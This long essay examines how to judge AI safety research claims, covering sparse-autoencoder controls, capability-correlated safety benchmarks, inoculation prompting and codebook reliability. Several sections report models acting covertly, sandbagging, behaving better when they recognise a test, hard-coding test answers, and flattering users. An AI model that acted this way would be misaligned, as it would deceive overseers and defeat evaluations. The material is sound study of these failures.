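Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each stands for one concept. There are too many components for people to examine, so researchers usually have a language model describe what activates each one. A language model then uses the description to predict which words in new examples activate the component, and the accuracy of these predictions is the component's interpretability score.

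Heap and colleagues used Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared trained models with several kinds of random ones, including models whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. They trained autoencoders on each version and scored 100 randomly chosen components from each autoencoder.

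For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent words scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers. A study of models trained on chess had also found that autoencoders did much better on trained models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts, like its less common words, appear rarely, so the input already has the kind of structure that autoencoders are designed to find.

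This means that there is still something to find in a random transformer. Each word has its own vector, so a component that responds only to one word is real, and a description that names the word is correct. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model learned this component in training. Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the average scores. In trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. They say that autoencoders may well capture something that trained models have learned, but that a high average score isn't enough to show it.

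Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed each component's direction at random, and in another they let it move only a limited distance from a random start. The partly random autoencoders came close to the fully trained ones on the usual measures, including the three below.

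| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a single component that matches a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a specific fact through the components | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also tried the opposite kind of control, using artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A method could pass either control and fail the other, because a control with nothing to find tests for false discoveries and one with known features tests for missed ones.

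Other measures do show that training makes a difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a test on a known circuit that a model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. Trained autoencoders controlled this circuit much better than autoencoders with random directions. Some interpretability methods also distinguish trained models from untrained ones. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search of individual dimensions in a model's activity found none of 175 features in untrained versions of two models and 11 in an untrained version of a third. These controls don't settle whether autoencoders are useful for making models safer.

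### When the explanation is a theorem

A theorem with a valid proof explains a real system only if its assumptions are close enough to true of that system. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The paper gave a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. But the paper was mainly about training neural networks, which is not a convex problem, so the theorem couldn't explain why Adam trained them well. Other researchers also later found a mistake in the proof.

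Santurkar and colleagues also prove that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother "under natural conditions". Their proof compares two networks with identical weights, one of which has a single added normalisation layer. Real networks usually have many such layers, and the two networks' weights would diverge as soon as training started. So they also measured how the error and the gradient changed along the path of training in an ordinary image classifier, and found that both changed much more smoothly with batch normalisation. This is a good way to support a theorem whose assumptions are doubtful, because it checks the conclusion directly, but it does not show how much of the faster training is due to the smoothness.

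In AI safety, the hardest assumptions to check are those about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can test how far current models and people fall short of the ideal debaters and judge assumed in the proof for debate, but they can't test how far future models will fall short. Some theory is meant to clarify a concept rather than describe a system, and it needs different tests.

### Keeping speculation apart from explanation

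Lipton and Steinhardt wanted researchers to keep speculating. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, a training method in which parts of the network switch off at random, for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section marked "Motivation". They also criticised their own papers, including one in which Steinhardt stated, without an experiment, that data with many dimensions give an attacker more room.

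*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* suggests that authors ask whether they trust an explanation enough to base a prediction on it or use it to build something. It suggests that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A paper with one simple idea and two negative results should be judged more favorably than one that combines three ideas and never shows which of them helped. The paper concedes that such standards can delay useful results. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) used several techniques without testing each one, and some later proved unnecessary, but waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile.

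Lipton and Steinhardt also wanted machine-learning conferences to make room for critical writing. That has partly happened. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, had tracks for position papers in 2025, which *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) examines. In one of the NeurIPS papers, *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences still have no reliable way to correct mistakes in papers they have accepted. The proposed track would publish challenges to particular results, rather than the criticism of the field's habits that a position track allows.

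Authors can also decide in advance what would count against their explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) examines whether autoencoder components help to match terms across databases and languages. The matching method gives extra weight to rare components, and that weighting alone might have produced the results. The researchers therefore compared their autoencoder with a random one that used the same weighting, and fixed the rule for interpreting the comparison beforehand. They would keep the paper's title only if the real autoencoder did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random one matched it to within noise on eight or more, they would describe their contribution as a weighting scheme. The random autoencoder did worse than the model's ordinary activity on every comparison, so the weighting alone couldn't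 explain the result.

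## Testing a claim to a better technique

People could easily see that batch normalisation sped up training, so they kept using it after its explanation failed. People who use a safety technique often can't see whether it worked, because the harm it is meant to prevent may be rare, hidden or years away, so they rely on a score. Five questions help in judging a better score. Is the measure tied to the safety property? Is the baseline, the simpler or existing method used for comparison, a strong one? Does the gain hold outside the training setting? Does it hold on newer models? Is it more than a by-product of general capability?

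### The measure, the baseline and the setting

A measure named for the right property can still test a different one. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, has two halves. In one, the passage given with each question doesn't say who did what, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The designers included the other half, in which the passage gives the answer, as a comparison. Ren, Basart and colleagues complain in *Safetywashing* (2024) that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported results from this second half as evidence of safety, although it mostly tests reading comprehension.

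A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Melis et al. showed this for language models when a well-tuned LSTM, an architecture from 1997, beat newer designs. If a method retrains a model to stop it from misbehaving, the simplest baseline is to instruct the original model not to misbehave. If the instruction works as well, the retraining has added nothing.

The third question matters most when a standard test has become familiar. Fine-tuning (further training) a model on a narrow bad task can make it misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o by mixing insecure computer code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual test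 questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the same questions came with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25%, so the remedy had mostly taught the model to behave well when the prompt didn't resemble the bad data.

A method that looks safe on one model may also fail on the next. The team that discovered emergent misalignment found that training on insecure code did not make a model broadly misaligned if the user in each training example asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that training and added a similar classroom framing to the test questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them 7.1% of the time.

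Other gains disappear because newer models no longer have the problem. ANLI, a language test built to fool the best models of its day, now ranks models much as general ability tests do. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on flaws that will remain or get worse as models grow.

### Safety scores and general capability

The last of the five questions is the subject of *Safetywashing*. Its title is the name that Ren and colleagues give to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and proceeded as follows:

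1. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. They used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They gave each model a capability score, its value on that combination. In symbols, model *i* scores (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
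4. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the safety results and the capability scores. It is 1 if the two put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low.

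| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
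| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Many of them tracked training compute just as closely, so a developer could improve its TruthfulQA result simply by training a bigger model. On the two ethics benchmarks in the table, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the difference between what a model knows and what it tends to do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

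### Objections to the correlation test

These correlations compare different models, whereas most technique claims compare one model before and after some treatment. This difference can matter. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also improves when the model gets more answers right, and across language models its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still be a good way to compare two methods on the same model, but they reply that researchers don't keep to such comparisons for long. Early work on images with added noise and blur used measures that controlled for general ability, and later researchers drifted away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer a measure with the control built in, such as root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy. Its correlation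 with accuracy was only 0.20.

A correlation also doesn't show why two scores rise together. The companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case part of the correlation would reflect real safety work. And several of the 26 models come from the same families, so they provide fewer than 26 independent comparisons.

A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods does less harm of that kind, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that this improvement would have come anyway, so it doesn't justify a claim to have advanced safety. They add that the same growth in capability makes misuse more dangerous, so total risk may not fall.

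A low or negative correlation doesn't prove quality either. WMDP gives a higher score for fewer correct answers, so a method could raise the score by damaging the model. Chen and colleagues' capability check guarded against this risk.

In 2025, Ren and several colleagues followed their own advice with a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy. They first question a model to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, and count a lie only when the two answers conflict. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

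The data in *Safetywashing* don't support its much broader final conclusion, that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide for safety research. The study shows that people who rely on plausible arguments may choose benchmarks that merely track capability. It doesn't test whether theory has helped researchers find problems worth measuring, and Ren and colleagues say that speculation can be useful for that.

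### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. The paper reports a large gain and unusually direct evidence of why that gain might be misleading.

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Since nobody can observe it directly, the team measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts, in this case principles that ruled out covert action and deception. The team then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks.

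| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This result does well on most of the five questions. It compares versions of the same model, so a difference in size can't explain the drop, and the tests went well beyond the training tasks. In a harder test, the team gave a model a hidden goal and then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, although further probing still brought out some misbehaviour. A study of o3 and o4-mini can't show whether the method works as well on later models.

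The lower rates of covert action are hard to interpret because, after the training, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The team intervened on this reasoning and found that a model acted covertly less often when it thought it was being tested than when it didn't. At least two explanations therefore fit the lower rates. The models may have become less willing to act covertly, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behaved well when they did. If the second explanation is right, the lower rates may not hold when people use the models outside tests.

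Test awareness probably doesn't fully explain the low rate of covert action. Suppose the trained o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test and still did so 13% of the time when it didn't. It would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to reach an overall rate of 0.4%. That would be a remarkably high share, but the written reasoning can't rule it out, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

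The technique claim still holds as stated. Covert actions did become much rarer in these environments, and anyone who runs the same tests should see the same drop. But most readers want to know whether the model will behave when nobody is testing it, and that depends on why the rate fell, which is a claim about understanding. OpenAI and Apollo could not establish the reason, and said that awareness of being tested may explain part of the drop. Progress on that question would require tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use itself. OpenAI and Apollo also did not address a model that already has its own goals and is deliberately deceiving its trainers, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

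### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a much simpler technique, and it came from a hypothesis about how models generalise. Two teams published it on the same day in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples and leave it out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered new questions in English and often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the same way greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each, such as writing insecure code.

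Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected answer to a test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. All four prompts did better than the simple alternative of training normally and adding an instruction against cheating afterwards. But small changes in wording could matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

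Both teams explain the effect in terms of surprise. If the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, the training examples are less surprising, so training on them does less to change the model's behaviour in general. But other explanations predict the same success.

A rival explanation for inoculation prompting results is that the model learns to tie everything in the training data to whatever prompt came with it. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and point out that an arbitrary fixed prompt can produce it. Removing the prompt would then reduce the bad behaviour, and sometimes the good behaviour too, regardless of the prompt's content.

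Several experiments bear on the choice between the two:

- Tan and colleagues tried a placebo, a prompt with wording close to a successful one but no mention of the bad behaviour. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, which favours surprise.
- Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, stronger prompts tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen programming experiment, no prompt brought out any cheating, yet the prompts still worked. That is awkward for the surprise account, unless they made cheating more likely by too little to show up.
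- Riché and Warncke repeated or extended seven published experiments. In the one on insecure code, an irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and the benefit of inoculation vanished when they rephrased the prompt many times over. Rephrased requests for the same behaviour should have worked if surprise were all that mattered.
- *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebos did. Some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. If the prompt had merely confined the misbehaviour to its own presence, restoring it should have removed the protection.

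Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary with the model and the data. Riché and Warncke say they can't determine how much of the effect each explains, and their evidence is limited because they used weaker models and only one training run per data point. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, their irrelevant prompts even made the traits spread more.

The inventors have had doubts too. In the discussion under the post that announced both papers, a member of the Wichers project wrote that the team had originally expected the instruction to work by making cheating an act of obedience, so that the model would not learn to defy its users. The member now thought that it worked by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training would not strengthen a cheating persona.

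The hypothesis has still been useful, because developers can use it to choose prompts by trying those that bring out the bad behaviour most strongly. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the researchers used this approach when their standard prompts often failed to bring out misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. They tried ten rephrasings and picked one about playing a "villainous and wicked advisor".

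The explanation also helps predict where the technique will fail. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in one distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Seven of ten models inoculated with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers used that prompt again, the rate was close to 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that a prompt is more likely to revive the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, though this is only a correlation. The subtitle of Tan and colleagues' paper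 originally said that the method can "suppress" traits, but they changed this to "reduce trait expression" for the conference version.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. They tested conditions closer to that kind of training, in which a model learns from its own answers. In GPT-4.1, these conditions roughly halved the misalignment that the exact inoculation prompt triggered, from about 22% to 12%. The change also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

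### The argument for metrics

Although scores can mislead in many ways, the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues for putting more effort into them. It reasons that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to influence the field must define metrics that correlate with progress on the problems they care about. Several of the center's researchers also worked on *Safetywashing*, which opens with a remark by the computer scientist David Patterson that benchmarks shape a field "for better or worse".

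The case for metrics rests on how machine learning has advanced. A metric turns a vague problem into one that many people can work on. It lets them compare very different methods and detect improvements too small to notice otherwise, which can add up over years. Automatic scoring is also faster and cheaper than human judgement, and usually less noisy. Supporters of metrics often cite ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Methods that did well on ImageNet also did well on many other tasks, though few researchers cared about sorting pictures of cats. Theory gave much less guidance, since researchers often couldn't explain why a method worked even after it had succeeded. On this view, a safety problem without a metric will attract little work, and that work will be hard to build on. The automated researchers that reduced ten alignment failures needed benchmarks that somebody had already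 supplied.

ImageNet was useful because success on it carried over to other tasks, and researchers have to show separately that the same is true of a safety metric. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges how hard this is. A benchmark must be cheap, easy to use, difficult to game and connected to a real problem. The effects of these qualities multiply, so a serious failure in one can ruin the benchmark.

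Inoculation prompting against sycophancy shows how a method can score well on a metric without solving the problem. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem and, separately, how often it solved such problems when the user suggested no answer. A model could do well on both measures and still never tell a mistaken user the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) checked for this on a rebuilt version of the task and found that inoculated models had mostly just stopped agreeing with the user and rarely corrected them. Stopping the bad behaviour may be enough when a model cheats on programming tests, but a user with a wrong answer also needs the right one, so the metric should have counted corrections.

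## Classifying a paper, then a whole literature

The tests for explanations and techniques apply to one claim at a time. Funders and reviewers often also want totals, such as how much of a year's safety research explained something and how much offered a new method. To get them, somebody has to decide what to count, write rules for sorting it, and check that a second person following the rules gets roughly the same answer.

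### Claims, papers and research agendas

The classification of a literature depends heavily on what the coder counts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a literature has ten papers in three research agendas. The first agenda has six papers, each with a technique claim as its main result and one measurement claim. The second has three papers, each with three understanding claims and one technique claim. The third has one paper, with three understanding claims and one measurement claim.

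| What the coder counts | Understanding | Technique | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 claims | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| 10 papers, by main claim | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 agendas, by the main claim of their papers | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Counting papers suggests that this field mostly builds methods, while counting agendas suggests that it mostly explains things. Both counts are correct. Measurement is missing from two of the rows because none of the main claims in them was a measurement.

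The totals for a literature depend on whether one counts papers or statements of what they contribute. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of language-processing research on African languages, covers 1,902 papers and 7,796 sentences about their contributions, or about four per paper. It sorts these sentences into knowledge, such as a finding about a method, and artifacts, such as a new method or dataset. These categories are close to understanding and technique, except that knowledge would also include measurements.

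Some analysts work with clusters of papers rather than single papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has a map of science made of clusters of papers that cite one another. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET analysts looked for clusters in which a substantial number of papers seemed relevant to safety. This makes a huge literature manageable, but it misses safety papers in clusters about other topics. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Cluster Dataset*, which documents a similar set of clusters, warns that some clusters have no single, clear topic. One label can't sensibly describe what such a cluster contributes.

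Smaller units are more informative but harder to code consistently. *SemEval-2021 Task 11* (2021) describes a trial in which 50 papers were annotated in a pilot round and the annotations were then revised. Agreement between the two rounds was 68% for whole sentences, 42% for phrases and 22% for the short three-part statements that were the project's final goal.

Claims are still the right unit for separating understanding from technique. After labelling the claims, a coder can also report, for each kind, the share of papers that make at least one such claim. Those shares add up to more than 100%, and they favour long papers, which have more chances to make every kind of claim.

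### One paper, claim by claim

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tests how well language models do classification work that people would otherwise give to a research assistant. The benchmark has 11 tasks, each with 50 labelled examples to learn from. *RAFT* makes all three kinds of claim, and one of its tasks is to recognise papers on AI safety, though it isn't a safety paper itself. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier puts the wrong items in a category or misses the right ones.

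| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers classify better than GPT-3 on average | Measurement | 0.735 against 0.627 |
| GPT-3 recognises safety papers better than crowd workers do | Measurement | 0.656 against 0.609 |
| Detailed instructions improve GPT-3's answers | Technique | 0.593, against 0.551 with only a list of labels |
| Showing GPT-3 the examples most similar to the new item also helps | Technique | 0.622, against 0.593 with random examples |
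| A limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, may be one reason GPT-3 does badly on some long texts | Understanding | No experiment |
| Crowd workers struggle on some tasks because they lack expertise | Understanding | A clear human lead on only one of four expert tasks, but no experts for comparison |

The technique claims are about accurate classification, so they count as claims about safety techniques only if sorting the safety literature is a safety task. On that task, detailed instructions raised the score only from 0.462 to 0.480, while similar examples raised it from 0.480 to 0.696. More than half of the average gain from instructions comes from a single task, spotting unfair terms of service. The comparisons used only 50 labelled examples per task, so the single-task figures are rough.

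No experiment supports either claim about understanding. To test the first, the team could have given the same texts to a model with a longer context window. Their existing results are mixed. Of the four tasks they mark as having long inputs, GPT-3 did worse than the crowd workers on two and slightly better on two. On one of the latter, neither GPT-3 nor the workers did much better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

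A coder should therefore record how well each claim is supported separately from what kind of claim it is. Otherwise, each guess in a paper about the reasons for its results can add to the count of understanding claims.

Alex and colleagues say that RAFT will track which improvements in models bring real-world benefits, a claim that doesn't fit the labels. They are claiming that the benchmark works as a measure, and they support this by arguing that its tasks are useful, not by comparing scores with benefits. A coder could label this a technique claim with no stated measure or give it a label of its own, as long as they make the same choice for every benchmark.

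The best single label for the whole paper would be measurement. That label describes RAFT fairly, but it doesn't cover four of the six claims in the table.

### Writing the rules

The first decision for a larger project is which papers to include. To estimate what share of a field's papers do something, coders need either every paper or a random sample. With a sample of 100 papers, an estimate of 40% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Some projects use the most cited papers instead. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023) did so to study influential accounts of what fact-checking tools are for. That is a good reason, but the results describe influential papers rather than typical ones.

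The coders then need a codebook, the written rules for assigning categories. Definitions of the three kinds of claim won't settle most of the difficult cases, so the codebook should cover them one by one. It might include rules like these:

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| A sentence gives a result and a reason for it | Code two claims |
| The authors hope to understand something in future work | Don't code it |
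| A method gets a good score, but the paper has no baseline | Technique, with "no baseline" recorded as its support |
| A model fails a test, and the paper gives no cause or remedy | Measurement |
| A proof | Code what it establishes, and record "proof" as its support |
| A new benchmark | Code its results as measurement, and record the benchmark in a separate field |

The codebook should also say which parts of a paper to read. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used only abstracts and left introductions and full papers for later work. Abstracts are quick to read and easy to collect, but relying on them alone can change the result. RAFT's abstract mentions neither of its two technique claims, so a coder who read only the abstract would conclude that the paper made none.

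Coders who label claims have an extra problem because two people may pick out different claims, and they can't compare labels until they have the same list. One solution is for both to extract claims independently, compare their lists, and agree on a final one before they start labelling.

Coders should expect to revise the rules. In the study of fact-checking tools, two of the researchers coded the papers once, clarified the definitions, drew a flowchart for the hardest judgement and coded everything again. Their agreement on that judgement was then 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can give partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Because they had already coded these papers once, the figure may be higher than two newcomers would reach with the same flowchart. It is safer to test the rules on a pilot set, revise them, and then measure agreement on new papers.

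*A Decade of Knowledge Graphs in Natural Language Processing* (2022) is a good model for dividing up the work. Two authors split 507 studies between them and both coded a random 50. They gave each study one label for its type of research but could give it several for its contributions. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 for research type and 0.76 for contribution. Agreement may have been higher for research type because the coders chose only one label, or because the two sets of categories differ.

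Agreement should be calculated from the labels that coders assigned before discussing them. For *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark for tracing how papers build on one another, three people labelled 50 papers independently and reached an alpha of 0.85, which was calculated before disagreements were resolved into final labels. Coders can then settle disputes by discussion or ask a third person to decide. They should keep the original labels, because readers may want to know how much the totals depend on how disputes were settled.

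### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label claims at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, not the Paul Cohen who surveyed the 1990 AI conference. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The following figures are constructed. Two coders label 100 claims as either understanding or technique.

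| | B says understanding | B says technique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says understanding** | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| **A says technique** | 10 | 34 | 44 |
| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

1. They agree on 42 + 34 = 76 claims, so observed agreement is 0.76.
2. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "understanding" for 0.56 × 0.52 = 0.291 of the claims and both would say "technique" for 0.44 × 0.48 = 0.211. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.502.
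3. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.52.

The coders' kappa is below 0.61, the minimum for "substantial" agreement by a common convention. Depending on how they resolve the 24 disputed claims, the share of understanding claims could be anywhere from 42% to 66%.

Kappa falls further when a category is rare. In a second constructed example, the coders look for claims that rest on a proof. Both find the same three, each finds four that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 89. They agree on 92 of the 100 claims, but they would agree on about 87 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.39. Most of their agreement comes from claims that obviously don't rest on a proof. Of the 11 claims that at least one coder accepted, they agreed on three.

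This matters for safety research because some of the most disputed categories are small. If 7% of papers belong to a category and two people code the same 50 papers, they should expect only three or four cases, so one changed label could change kappa a lot. They could double-code extra papers that seem likely to belong to the category, provided they report those results separately.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one coder is consistently more generous. If all 24 disputes in the first example went the same way, with A saying "understanding" and B saying "technique", kappa would rise slightly, to 0.54, even though A would put 66% of the claims under understanding and B only 42%. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements would show this difference. When a claim or paper can have several labels, coders can make one table for each label, with "yes" and "no" as the categories.

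### What published coding projects disclose

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) coded 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences to find out what the field values. They coded ten papers together until they reached consensus, then labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. Two people coded 40% of the papers. A sentence could have several labels, and the first version of the study lists 67 values, including performance, novelty and efficiency.

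The coders agreed 87% of the time, but a version of kappa that allows several labels per item was only 0.45. There are so many values that most must be absent from most sentences, so this gap probably has the same cause as the one in the proof example. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, describes the same study and gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. A reader who saw only the thesis would think the labels were substantially reliable, and would be more doubtful if they had seen only the 0.45. Anyone who reports a reliability score should therefore name the exact statistic and say what the coders were agreeing about.

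One of the values is "Understanding (for researchers)", which was among the values papers used most often to justify themselves. This label correctly records that researchers valued understanding, but it doesn't show whether they gained any. For example, one sentence with the label says that the reasons for batch normalisation's effectiveness "are still poorly understood", and another describes a better understanding as a goal for future work. Identifying papers that did improve understanding would require a different codebook.

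Birhane and colleagues also published their scores for individual papers, which lets readers find mistakes in them. One paper, for example, has a 0 for how well it justifies its connection to a social need, on a scale from 1 to 4. Small mistakes like this are probably common in hand coding.

The safety task in RAFT has much more detailed instructions but less evidence of reliability. Its labels come from a database of research on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built the database in 2019 and 2020, partly to help donors assess safety organisations. To qualify, a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of making such AI go well, and its contents must help with that challenge. It must also have substantive content on safety, be aimed at researchers and meet a low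 quality threshold.

The instructions call judging motivation "inherently subjective", but they include the test because many papers on subjects such as adversarial examples are relevant to safety but were written for other reasons, and would otherwise qualify. A coder must therefore guess whether a paper would have been written if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. When a paper is speculative, it is harder to tell safety work from other work, and the rule is to lean towards including it.

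This rule affects any later count of understanding and technique, because it admits foundational work on decision theory and excludes many tested defences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection, which favoured papers that propose algorithms, had roughly the opposite effect. If one review finds much more theory than another, the reason may be their different selection rules.

Riedel says that he and Deibel "undoubtedly made mistakes" in applying their criteria, and the documentation doesn't report how often two people would agree. RAFT offers only an indirect check. Five crowd workers voted on each of 100 papers, guided by the instructions and 50 examples, and scored 0.609 against the database's labels. Alex and colleagues point to the workers' lack of expertise, but the criteria might also be too subjective for anyone to apply consistently. To separate these explanations, a second group of safety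 researchers would have to label the papers.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, started without human labels. The team collected texts on alignment and had an algorithm sort them into five clusters of similar texts. They named the clusters only after looking at them, and called the names "putative". Users of this kind of algorithm choose the number of clusters, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. They also warn that texts in one cluster needn't share a method or an agenda.

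They report no test in which people sorted the texts independently, so the names are best treated as guesses about what the texts in each cluster have in common. Similar wording is also weak evidence that two papers make the same kind of claim, because a paper explaining deception in language models would share most of its vocabulary with a paper on training it away.

They observed that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work tends to appear as preprints. Someone who collects only preprints, or only forum posts, will therefore misjudge the balance between theoretical and applied work, however carefully they classify each item.

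### Language models as coders

Before capable language models were available, Birhane and colleagues tried to automate this kind of coding by training a simple program for each value. The programs used only which words a sentence contained. Most scored an F1 of about 0.5 or less on 300 new sentences, and the one for "unifying ideas" scored zero. The exceptions, which scored above 0.75, were mostly for values that authors express in a few predictable words, such as "accuracy". A program like this would probably find technique claims more easily than understanding claims, since authors tend to report better scores in standard phrases.

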